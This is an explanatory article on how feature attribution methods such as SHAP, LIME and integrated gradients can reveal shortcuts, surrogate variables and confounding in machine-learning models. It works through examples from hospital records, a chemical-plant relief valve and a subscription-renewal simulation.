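# Using feature attributions to detect surrogate variables and spurious shortcuts in machine-learning models

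## Shortcuts, surrogate variables and feature attributions

Feature attribution methods divide a machine-learning model's prediction into contributions from each of its inputs. Analysts apply them mostly to models too complicated to interpret directly. A common use is to check whether a model that predicts well does so for reasons that will still hold in practice. Sometimes those reasons do not hold. For example, a model that estimates a patient's risk of death may depend more on a treatment the patient received than on the illness, and a model that reads chest X-rays may depend on a mark that one hospital leaves on its films.

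### Models, test data and shortcuts

In supervised learning, the kind of machine learning discussed here, a program fits a function, called the model, to past examples. Each example consists of features, which are the model's inputs, and a label, which is the outcome it has to predict. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network for intensive care, where age and existing illnesses are features and whether the patient died is the label. In an image, every pixel is a feature. Developers usually split their examples at random into training data and test data. They fit the model to the training data and then measure its accuracy on the test data, which were not used for fitting.

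A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but fails when conditions change. For example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a model can learn to detect cows by detecting grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a three-layer network trained to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when shape and location were no longer linked, which showed that it had been classifying by location.

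The training pictures could not have ruled this out, because shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the two classes (the moons are smaller, so they have fewer white pixels). Ordinary test accuracy doesn't distinguish these rules either. A random split gives the test data the same correlations as the training data, so a model that depends on location scores as high as one that depends on shape. Distinguishing them requires data that differ systematically from the training data, such as pictures with the locations shuffled.

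A model can therefore score well on test data while relying on irrelevant features. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out messages correctly. The word "Posting" was among those that most influenced its predictions, though it has no connection with either subject. It appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

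Distribution shift is a change between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on. It can affect sensible features as well as irrelevant ones like "Posting". In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model on one year of hospital records to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the following three years. A record of atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, improved the predictions at first. New technology and staffing then changed how long the procedure for that disorder took, and by the end the same feature was making the predictions worse.

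### Confounders, surrogates and suppressors

A feature can predict a label without causing it. Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) attribute such correlations to either chance or a third variable, called a confounder, that drives both correlated variables. In their example, the moon's phase governs both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so tides and brightness correlate although neither affects the other.

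Machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" more loosely. Bell and Wang closely read 65 works and found that the word was applied to correlations that are irrelevant to the task, that do not carry over to new data, that a human would not use, or that do harm when used. For shortcuts, the relevant criterion is failure on new data. Moonlight is an acceptable predictor of tides by that standard, because the moon's cycle is unlikely to change.

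A surrogate variable is a recorded feature that predicts the label because it stands in for an unrecorded cause. For example, night-time brightness can be a surrogate for the moon's phase if the data don't include the phase. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) found that among pneumonia patients in 1989 hospital records, a history of asthma was associated with about 20% lower odds of dying. They attributed this to the more aggressive care that patients with chronic conditions often get. On that reading, asthma is a surrogate for care. Operational actions, which people take in response to a hazard, can also become surrogates. Examples include giving a drug or opening a relief valve. A record of such an action carries information about the hazard that prompted it.

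A surrogate variable can predict outcomes well for years. It becomes a shortcut when it is no longer correlated with the unrecorded cause, as asthma would in a hospital that gave asthma patients no extra attention.

A surrogate model, as distinct from a surrogate variable, is a simplified copy that analysts build to see how a complicated model behaves. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, call such a copy an "explanation model".

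Suppressors are harder to grasp because they have no relation to the label, yet using them can improve a model's predictions. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a minimal example. One feature is a signal plus a disturbance, $x_1 = s + d$, and the other is the disturbance alone, $x_2 = d$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ recovers the signal exactly. It gives both features weights of the same size, even though $x_2$ contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues give a clinical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure and is unrelated to age, but normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will then use age to correct the blood-pressure reading, so age will look important.

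### What a feature attribution is

A feature attribution is a score for how much a feature contributed to a given prediction. Haufe and colleagues distinguish local methods, which give a feature such as age a separate score for every patient, from global methods, which give it a single score for the whole model.

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is the family of methods that Lundberg and Lee introduced. It rests on a rule from game theory for sharing a profit among partners. Let the partners join one at a time, note how much the profit rises as each one joins, and average these gains over every order in which they could have arrived. With features as the partners and the prediction as the profit, the score of feature $i$ is

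$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features, $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the output one would expect from the model knowing only the features in $S$. The bracket is the change that $i$ brings when it joins $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

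An invented model shows the arithmetic. It estimates the risk of death from two yes-or-no features, fever and low blood oxygen. Its output is 8% for patients with neither, 12% for fever alone, 20% for low oxygen alone and 40% for both. Half of all patients have a fever and half have low oxygen, independently of each other. For a patient with both, the four values of $v$ are:

- knowing nothing, the average over all patients: 20
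- knowing only the fever, the average of 12 and 40: 26
- knowing only the low oxygen, the average of 20 and 40: 30
- knowing both: 40

With two features there are two orderings, so each fraction equals one half:

$$\phi_{\text{fever}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(26-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-30) = 8$$

$$\phi_{\text{oxygen}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(30-20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40-26) = 12$$

Fever adds 6 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, because the two conditions are worse together than apart. The formula averages these, so fever scores 8. The scores for the two conditions sum to 20, the difference between the average prediction of 20% and this patient's 40%. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores that have local accuracy, give an absent feature a score of zero, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the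 feature contributes more.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula reduces to the feature's weight times the difference between its value and the average. Most other models require much more computation, because each added feature doubles the number of groups $S$. Lundberg and colleagues found a fast exact algorithm for models made of decision trees, but for other models analysts usually approximate the result. They must also decide what "not knowing" a feature means. Averaging over the patients, as above, is one option.

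### Other attribution methods

LIME, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a small linear surrogate model around one prediction. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting words or greying out patches of a picture, and runs the original model on each copy. It then fits the surrogate to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original input. The surrogate's coefficients are the attributions.

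Gradient methods start from the rate at which the output changes when a feature changes slightly, but this rate can be misleading. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is responsible for the entire output. The paper's method, integrated gradients, accumulates the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input. The scores therefore add up to the difference in output between the baseline and the input.

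Two sound attribution methods can disagree even about a trivial function. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two numbers, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to $x_1$, because it is the smaller number at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective", so an analyst who treats either as the plain truth about the model overinterprets it.

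*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents layer-wise relevance propagation. The method distributes a neural network's output score over the neurons of the previous layer, in proportion to what each one fed forward, and repeats this layer by layer back to the pixels. The total score stays the same at every layer.

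Additive models need no separate method, because the model is already a sum. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe one such model, the explainable boosting machine:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

$\beta_0$ is a constant and $g$ is a link function, which converts between the predicted outcome and the scale on which the contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, a curve that turns one feature's value into added or reduced risk. To make a prediction, one looks up each of the patient's feature values on its curve and adds the results. The model can also include terms for pairs of features. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) shows a shape function for a measure of blood oxygenation in intensive care, with high risk at low values and low risk near 1,000.

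### How to read the plots

The SHAP bar chart has one bar per feature, and the bar's length is the feature's average absolute SHAP value. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, a tutorial in SHAP's documentation, the top three features in a simulated model of customer retention are the discount offered, advertising spending and the number of bugs reported. The chart ranks the features but doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and the averaging can hide a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people.

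The summary plot, or beeswarm plot, restores both. Each feature has a row, and each person is a dot in every row. The dot's horizontal position is the SHAP value, with positions to the right of zero raising the prediction. Its colour shows the feature's own value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots pile up where many people share a position. SHAP's documentation page for the *beeswarm plot* uses a model of who earns more than $50,000 a year, in which young people, shown as blue dots in the age row, have lower predictions. In a model of mortality among 14,407 Americans, Lundberg and colleagues found long tails to the right for many medical tests, which had little importance on average but added a lot of risk for the few people whose results were far out of range.

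A dependence plot shows a single feature, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical. Vertical scatter at a single value is a sign that the feature interacts with others. In the mortality data, for instance, a systolic blood pressure of 180 added more risk for the young than for the old. A shape function looks similar but is a single line with no scatter.

Nohara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2021), in *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation*, scanned a summary plot of records from 1,534 stroke patients for interesting features, then drew a dependence plot for each. One such feature was the ratio of albumin to globulin, two blood proteins. Patients with a high ratio had SHAP values of about −0.3. The scale for a yes-or-no outcome is usually the logarithm of the odds, so this multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by $e^{-0.3}$,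 or 0.74. The study also found that credit was split among ten overlapping scores of how well patients managed daily activities. Added together, these scores became the second most important feature in the model. A surrogate that several columns record in slightly different ways could also rank lower than it should, and someone who reads only the top of the chart could miss it.

For images, software draws the scores as a heatmap over the pixels, also called an attribution map. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies layer-wise relevance propagation to images of tissue samples. In its heatmaps, red pixels count in favour of the class and blue pixels count against it, on a scale from −1 to 1. Such a map shows which pixels mattered, but not whether they mattered because of their colour, their texture or the outline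 they belong to.

### What makes an analyst suspicious

An implausible feature near the top of the ranking, such as "Posting", is the easiest sign to notice. Ribeiro and colleagues cite another dataset in which the patient's identification number correlated strongly with the label, which is very hard to spot in the raw data and obvious in a list of top features. But surprise alone is weak evidence of a shortcut. Clinicians had not expected the albumin ratio in the stroke model, yet Nohara and colleagues interpreted it as a real prognostic factor.

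An effect with the wrong sign is more informative because it contradicts existing knowledge. In the pneumonia records of Lengerich and colleagues, the risk of death fell once creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood, rose above 5 mg/dL, a level that indicates advanced kidney failure. A history of chest pain was associated with more than 30% lower odds of dying. Neither condition is beneficial in itself, so treatment is the most likely explanation for both effects.

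Jumps in risk at round numbers are evidence of human decisions, because treatment guidelines often set thresholds at round numbers and there is no biological reason for risk to change abruptly there. Lengerich and colleagues found an abrupt rise in risk where systolic blood pressure drops below 80, and in older intensive-care records they found steps at the ages of 50, 55 and 60. They wrote statistical tests that automatically search shape functions for jumps and reversals. The tests can find a jump only if the model can represent one. Boosted trees can, but the smooth curves of early additive models would tend to blur it.

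In images, the corresponding sign is a heatmap that highlights areas outside the object. Bell and Wang describe a pneumonia model whose heatmaps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, and other researchers have traced a classifier's success to a watermark. But some background is legitimate evidence. In a picture of a cabbage butterfly that Sundararajan and colleagues analysed, integrated gradients highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect. Whether that is a fault depends on the settings in which the model will have to identify butterflies.

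## How an action taken against a hazard comes to predict it

An operational action that prevents accidents can receive a large positive attribution in a model that predicts them. This happens when the records include the action but not the hazard that prompted it. It can happen even with a sound model and ample data, as an invented example shows.

### A worked example

Suppose that pressure builds up dangerously in 20% of the batches at a chemical plant. The operators usually notice, but they don't record it. They open a relief valve in 90% of the hazardous batches and, out of caution, in 5% of the safe ones. A hazardous batch leads to an accident 50% of the time if the valve stays shut and 25% of the time if they open it. For a safe batch the figure is 1% either way. The expected counts in 10,000 batches are:

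| Batches | Valve opened | Accidents | Valve left shut | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous (2,000) | 1,800 | 450 | 200 | 100 |
| Safe (8,000) | 400 | 4 | 7,600 | 76 |
| All (10,000) | 2,200 | 454 | 7,800 | 176 |

If a model's only feature is the valve's position, its best prediction is the accident rate for that position, which is 20.6% (454/2,200) when the valve is open and 2.3% (176/7,800) when it is shut. The average over all batches is 6.3%. With a single feature, the SHAP value is the prediction minus the average, so it is +14.3 percentage points for an open valve and −4.0 for a shut one. Both predictions are correct for this plant, where batches with an open valve have about nine times the accident rate of the others.

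The effect of the valve is a different quantity, because it compares the same batches with the valve open and shut. If the operators opened it every time, the risk would be 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 1% = 5.8%. If they never opened it, the risk would be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%. The two calculations differ only in how they weight the hazard. With $a$ for the valve's position and $h$ for whether the batch is hazardous,

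$$P(\text{accident} \mid a) = \sum_h P(\text{accident} \mid a, h)\,P(h \mid a)$$

$$P(\text{accident} \mid do(a)) = \sum_h P(\text{accident} \mid a, h)\,P(h)$$

where $do(a)$ means that someone sets the valve to $a$ whatever the state of the batch. The model's prediction follows the first formula. It uses the share of hazardous batches at each valve position, which is 82% for open and 2.6% for shut. The second formula uses 20% for both. Had the valve stayed shut, the 2,200 batches in which the operators opened it would have had 904 accidents instead of 454. Opening it halved the risk of a very dangerous group, which was still more dangerous than the rest.

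The reversal can occur even when operators are poor at recognizing hazardous batches. If they opened the valve in only 13% of hazardous batches and 5% of safe ones, the accident rate would be 10.5% with the valve open and 10.1% with it shut. The reversal can also occur when the remedy is strong. With the original operators, opening the valve would have to cut the accident risk in a hazardous batch from 50% to about 2.5% before the records showed any benefit.

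Now suppose that a lottery decides when to open the valve, again in 22% of batches. Hazardous batches are then equally common at both positions, so the accident rates are the causal ones. The model's predictions stay as they were:

| Valve | Model's prediction | Accident rate under the operators | Accident rate under the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20.6% | 20.6% | 5.8% |
| Left shut | 2.3% | 2.3% | 10.8% |
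| All batches | 6.3% | 6.3% | 9.7% |

The model now overstates one risk by a factor of more than three and understates the other by a factor of nearly five. It also ranks the batches in the wrong order. Its AUC falls from 0.77 to 0.45, which is worse than guessing. AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen accident case a higher risk than a randomly chosen case without an accident, with ties counted as half. As with the stars and moons, testing on a random split of the original records would not have revealed these errors.

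Removing the valve from the model doesn't solve the problem, because the model would then predict 6.3% for every batch, which is the risk under the present operators and matches neither 5.8% nor 10.8%. Fitting the model only to batches with a shut valve would give 2.3% again. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (2020) states the general result that a model fitted to untreated cases underestimates the risk of going untreated when riskier cases have tended to get a treatment that lowers their risk.

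*The risks of risk assessment* (Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes the same pattern in PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk based on the records of over 400,000 New Zealanders. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes drugs to lower it, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the entry for the drugs lowers the prediction to 8%. This is probably because earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led to the prescription and also raised the risk. Fitting the model only to people who don't take the drugs would also give about 8%, but that figure doesn't estimate her risk if she stopped taking them.

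### Four kinds of surrogate

A causal diagram has an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. In the valve example, arrows run from the hazard to both the action and the accident. A third arrow runs from the action to the accident, because the action lowers the risk. The model's attribution to the action combines this protective effect with the association between action and accident that comes from the hazard causing both. In this case, the association is much larger than the protective effect.

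Sometimes an action predicts an outcome without affecting it. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, simulated 20,000 hospital patients in whom diabetes caused both kidney disease and insulin prescriptions, while insulin had no effect on the kidneys. Their model was given the prescriptions but not the diabetes diagnosis. It predicted kidney disease well, with an AUC of 0.80 and accurate risk estimates. In the SHAP summary plot, insulin was the strongest predictor, ahead of age, high blood pressure and smoking. The plot alone can't show whether insulin damages the kidneys or is only prescribed to patients whose diabetes does.

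A trait that stands for unrecorded protective treatment has a different diagram. An arrow leads from the trait to the treatment and another from the treatment to a better outcome, with no hidden common cause. Asthma and extra care in the pneumonia records fit this pattern. The trait may be harmful in itself, but the treatment more than offsets the harm. The treatment can also come after the prediction. QRISK3, which British doctors use to decide whether to prescribe statins, estimates the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that patients began during those years. A person can therefore appear to be at low risk because similar people later started taking statins.

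A clinician's order for a test can be a surrogate for the clinician's suspicion. The patient's condition raises the suspicion, which leads to the order, and the condition also affects the outcome. The order has no direct effect on the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied how such orders relate to survival, using the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, the mere presence of an order was associated with the odds of being alive three years later. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

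Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 a.m. had a three-year survival rate of 85.4%, lower than patients with an abnormal count at 4 p.m. (93.0% for low counts and 91.4% for high ones). Doctors mostly see very sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test is a surrogate for how ill the patient seemed. Whether the patient was in a hospital bed or at a clinic explained only part of the association between hour and survival, which suggests that the hour is a surrogate for several things.

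*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model can predict outcomes from traces of this kind, using 42.9 million admissions to American hospitals. A neural network was given basic details about the patient and admission, plus the items billed on the first day, but no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. It predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full records. The comparison is rough, because the two models were trained at different hospitals and the bills covered drugs and procedures as well as tests. Still, most of the ranking ability was available without physiological measurements.

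Filling in missing laboratory results does not necessarily hide which tests clinicians ordered. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a system that estimates the missing values before it makes a prediction, but the prediction model still had partial access to information about which tests had been ordered.

The hospital is the common cause when the predictor is a mark of site or equipment. It determines both what the mark looks like and how common the disease is among the people who come there. The mark has no direct causal link to any patient's illness. In the pneumonia case that Bell and Wang discuss, technicians at different hospitals put the metal token in slightly different positions, so its position was informative about how common pneumonia was at each hospital. Because the association depends entirely on which hospitals are in the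 data, adding another can make it disappear or reverse.

An attribution can also have an unexpected sign because of how the data were selected, even when the feature isn't a surrogate. In a simulation by Carriero and colleagues, age raised the risk of kidney disease, but the SHAP plot showed older patients at lower risk. The data covered only people in hospital, and both age and kidney disease make a hospital stay more likely. Older patients in hospital were therefore more likely to be there for a reason other than kidney disease. The association is real among hospital patients but would mislead anyone who applied it to the general population.

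### The subscription-renewal simulation

In a simulation the true effects are known, so one can compare them with the attributions for each feature. The customer-retention tutorial in SHAP's documentation simulates 10,000 customers and trains boosted trees on eight features to predict who will renew a subscription. The features leave out two causes of renewal, how much the customer needs the product and how many bugs the customer ran into.

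| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plots | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None; encountering bugs lowers renewal | Unrecorded need |
| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Small increase | Unrecorded need |
| Advertising spending | More spending, more renewals | None | Overlap with usage and time since last upgrade |
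| Sales calls | Increase, but too small | Larger increase | Credit shared with "interactions" |
| State of the economy | Increase | Increase | No difference |

The discount works like the relief valve. Sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, so a large discount is a sign of low need. In the simulation's code, an increase of one standard deviation in need adds about 0.18 to a customer's renewal score, whereas raising the discount from zero to its 50% maximum adds only 0.025.

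Bug reports are similarly misleading because people who need the product use it more and bother to report its faults. Both patterns look odd enough to make an analyst investigate. The error about advertising is more dangerous because it looks plausible, so a company could act on it and discover the mistake only after spending the money.

The tutorial then tries to correct the errors with double machine learning, a method for estimating causal effects. One model predicts advertising spending from the other features, and a second predicts renewal from the same features. A third step checks whether the unexplained part of spending is related to the unexplained part of renewal. This worked for advertising because the records contained everything that influenced both spending and renewal, and the method found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85).

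The method failed for the discount, estimating a large negative effect even after adjustment for all the other features. The adjustment can remove only what the recorded features explain, and much of the influence of customers' need remained in the unexplained part of the discount. In the tutorial's sales call example, a model without the "interactions" feature came closer to the true effect. Sales calls lead to further interactions with the customer, so adjusting for interactions would have hidden part of the calls' effect.

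An analyst can't tell from the plots which of these situations applies. SHAP's bar chart can group features that carry overlapping information, and it correctly linked advertising to usage and upgrades. But it showed discounts and bug reports as fairly independent of everything else in the table, which an analyst could easily find reassuring. The feature they overlapped with was not in the table, so someone who knew the business had to suggest it. Estimating the effect of discounts would require a measure of need or some discounts given at random.

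### When relying on a surrogate is legitimate

Bell and Wang argue that whether a correlation is spurious depends on what people want the model to do and is not a fixed property of the data. They observe that researchers who define spurious correlations as those that fail to generalise rarely say to which data. Any correlation would fail to hold in some conceivable dataset, so unless the data are specified, every correlation would count as spurious under this definition.

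The valve example supports their view. An experienced engineer who heard that the operators had opened the valve would also infer that something was wrong, so the model's inference is neither irrelevant nor unlike a human's. Whether the inference will hold or do harm depends on how the model is used. Regardless of the use, always opening the valve lowers the risk by five points compared with never opening it. Whether it is a problem that a model gets this effect backwards does depend on the use.

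An action taken against a hazard can be used to forecast outcomes as long as the policy behind it stays the same. An insurer who wants to know how many accidents to expect next year can use the 20.6% and 2.3% as they stand if the operators carry on as before. The finance team in the SHAP tutorial can likewise use bug reports to forecast revenue. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues recommend models based on clinicians' actions for planning staff and beds. Agniel and colleagues object to treating the traces of hospital routine as noise, since these traces can improve predictions when analysts model them explicitly.

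Choosing actions is different because it changes the policy that the predictions depend on. A manager who took the valve's +14.3 points as a reason to keep it shut would raise accidents per 10,000 batches from 630 to 1,080. Low predictions carry a similar danger, since a patient may be at low risk because current care is adequate. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (2023) therefore recommends models that predict the outcome under a specified treatment, both when predictions will guide treatment and when treatment patterns will differ from those in the training data.

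Such models need information that the records may lack. In homelessness services, caseworkers decide who gets scarce housing partly based on things they learn in conversation and never log. According to *Learning Risk Scores Robust to Unobserved Confounders* (Edmonds, Ye and colleagues, 2026), scores learned from those records give too low a priority to the people whose unrecorded circumstances persuaded caseworkers to house them. The records can't show how strongly these circumstances influenced decisions, so the paper's method assumes a limit on that influence and prepares for the worst case within it.

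Monitoring a model's accuracy after deployment may not expose the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which a hospital limits radiotherapy for patients with terminal cancer to those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond best to radiation. They now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between them and the other patients and raises the model's AUC. If a hospital instead starts giving an effective treatment to high-risk patients, they do better and the AUC can fall. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy of treating everybody or nobody, but they are enough to show that a stable or rising AUC isn't evidence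 of benefit.

A model that relies on a surrogate for people's judgement loses the source of its signal if it replaces those people. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe models that predict by "looking over clinician's shoulders". For example, a model may learn that an order for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, predicts a heart attack, but the order exists only because a doctor already suspected one. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still reports a high risk because of the order. If a hospital relied on the model to decide whom to test, the orders would no longer reflect a doctor's independent suspicion.

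Moving a model to another hospital can have a milder version of the same effect, because clinicians there order tests and treatments for different reasons. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that this is why hospitals have to retrain such models, since the biology of disease changes little between hospitals. Retraining can restore the model's accuracy, but the model will then depend on the habits of the new hospital's clinicians.

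## What an attribution score proves in theory

### The same plot from different causes

An attribution method uses a trained model and usually a sample of data, and the training program uses only the recorded features and labels. Suppose two real-world processes produce records with the same joint distribution, meaning that every combination of feature values and label is equally common in both. Apart from random variation, the same training program will then produce the same model from either set of records, and the same attribution method will give the same scores.

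The valve example shows how much this leaves undetermined. Three hypothetical chemical plants have identical records. At each, operators open the valve in 22% of batches, and the accident rate is 20.6% with the valve open and 2.3% with it shut.

- Plant A is the original one. Unrecorded pressure prompts the operators to open the valve, which halves the risk in hazardous batches.
- Plant B has no pressure problem. The operators open the valve at random, and a fault in it causes accidents.
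- Plant C has the same pressure problem as plant A and the same operators, but the valve isn't connected to anything. Hazardous batches lead to an accident 24.9% of the time and safe ones 1.7% of the time, whatever the valve's position.

| Plant | SHAP value of an open valve | Accident rate if always opened | Accident rate if never opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +14.3 points | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| B | +14.3 points | 20.6% | 2.3% |
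| C | +14.3 points | 6.3% | 6.3% |

The manager should open the valve more often at plant A and leave it shut at plant B, while at plant C it makes no difference. Neither more batches nor a better attribution method would help tell the plants apart, because the three distributions are exactly the same. Martin and Haufe (2026) state in *cc-Shapley* that observations alone do not usually determine what causes what, and that adding a model trained on them does not change this. Someone would have to inspect the pipes, measure the pressure or open the valve at random.

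An attribution cannot identify an unrecorded cause. It might still establish which recorded features the model relies on, depending on how the method handles correlated features.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

Analysts mostly choose between two definitions of $v(S)$, the term in the Shapley formula for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are known:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

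$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$$

$x_S$ stands for the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ for the remaining features. The conditional version averages the model's output over the cases that share the known values. The interventional version writes the known values into every case in the data, whether or not they fit with the rest of the case, and averages the outputs. The two averages are equal when the features are independent, as fever and low oxygen were in the earlier example.

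They disagree when features correlate. Take a model that simply outputs its first feature, $f = x_1$, and ignores the second. Both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.9. For a case in which both equal 1, the values are:

| Known features | Conditional $v$ | Interventional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.9 | 0 |
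| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the third row differs. Among cases with $x_2 = 1$, the average of $x_1$ is 0.9. But writing $x_2 = 1$ into every record leaves $x_1$ as it was, with an average of 0. The conditional scores are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0.9) = 0.55$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.9-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = 0.45$$

and the same sums with the interventional values give 1 and 0.

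A non-zero interventional score shows reliance, because a feature that the model ignores always scores zero. A conditional score reflects any association between the feature and the model's output, including association through other features, so it can mislead someone looking for shortcuts. If $x_1$ is a sign of disease and $x_2$ is a hospital's mark, the conditional scores make a sound model appear to rely on the mark. If these roles are reversed, the sign of disease gets almost half the credit although the model never uses it, which makes a bad model look better than it is.

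Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but approximated them with interventional ones, which are easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation is the right definition and that researchers who tried to improve it made SHAP worse. They distinguish a feature in the world from the corresponding input to the model. A hidden common cause may link the features in the world, but only the inputs cause the model's output. To find an input's effect, one sets it to a value and leaves the other inputs at their usual distribution, which is the interventional calculation.

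The word "interventional" can easily mislead, because the intervention changes only an input to the model, not the plant itself. When the model has a single feature, the two definitions give the same score, so the valve's +14.3 points is an interventional score at all three plants, including the one where the valve prevents accidents.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues reply that each definition suits a different question. They trained a model on loan records to predict default, then set each applicant's top-scoring features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional scores to choose the features. An applicant who wants to change the decision of the bank's model needs to know which features that model uses.

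Their second experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores found more of the 40 genes because they also gave credit to dropped genes. However, interventional scores did about as well when the model itself spread weight over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours. All 40 genes were in the data, so the experiment shows that conditional scores can recover a recorded cause that the model left out. Recognizing a surrogate for an unrecorded cause is harder.

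Conditional scores can be nonzero even for features that the model never received. Chen and colleagues fitted a linear model of mortality to a survey of 25,535 Americans and left out body mass index. The conditional score for body mass index was clearly above zero because it correlates with waist circumference and other features that the model used. They suggest that conditional scores could expose a model that depends indirectly on an excluded attribute such as race, though they note that a plain analysis of correlations can also find surrogate variables.

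Michiels, De Vos and Suykens (2023), in *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*, avoid the choice by splitting each conditional score into a direct part and a part that comes through other features. In the example above, the 0.55 for $x_1$ is entirely direct and the 0.45 for $x_2$ is entirely indirect, which shows that the model ignores $x_2$. The indirect part does not establish causation, however. In one of their illustrations, a model predicts heart attacks from heart rate alone, and obesity gets an indirect score because losing weight could slow the heart. The score would be the same if obesity and a fast heart rate merely had a common cause, in which case losing weight would not help.

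### The objection about unrealistic inputs

Interventional scores also have a weakness, because they query the model on combinations of features that hardly ever occur. In the example, only about 2% of real cases with $x_1 = 1$ have a negative $x_2$, but the interventional average gives $x_2$ a negative value half the time. This is harmless for $f = x_1$, but a flexible model trained on almost no data in that region gives close to arbitrary outputs there, and the score includes them. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised this objection for work on financial risk, where querying such combinations can produce implausibly large scores for highly correlated features.

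The objection is weaker than it looks for detecting shortcuts, because an input that separates a shortcut from the real signal is bound to be rare or absent in the original data, as in the stars and moons example. The useful distinction is between combinations that could occur after a distribution shift, such as one hospital's mark on a film with another hospital's mix of diseases, and combinations that could never occur.

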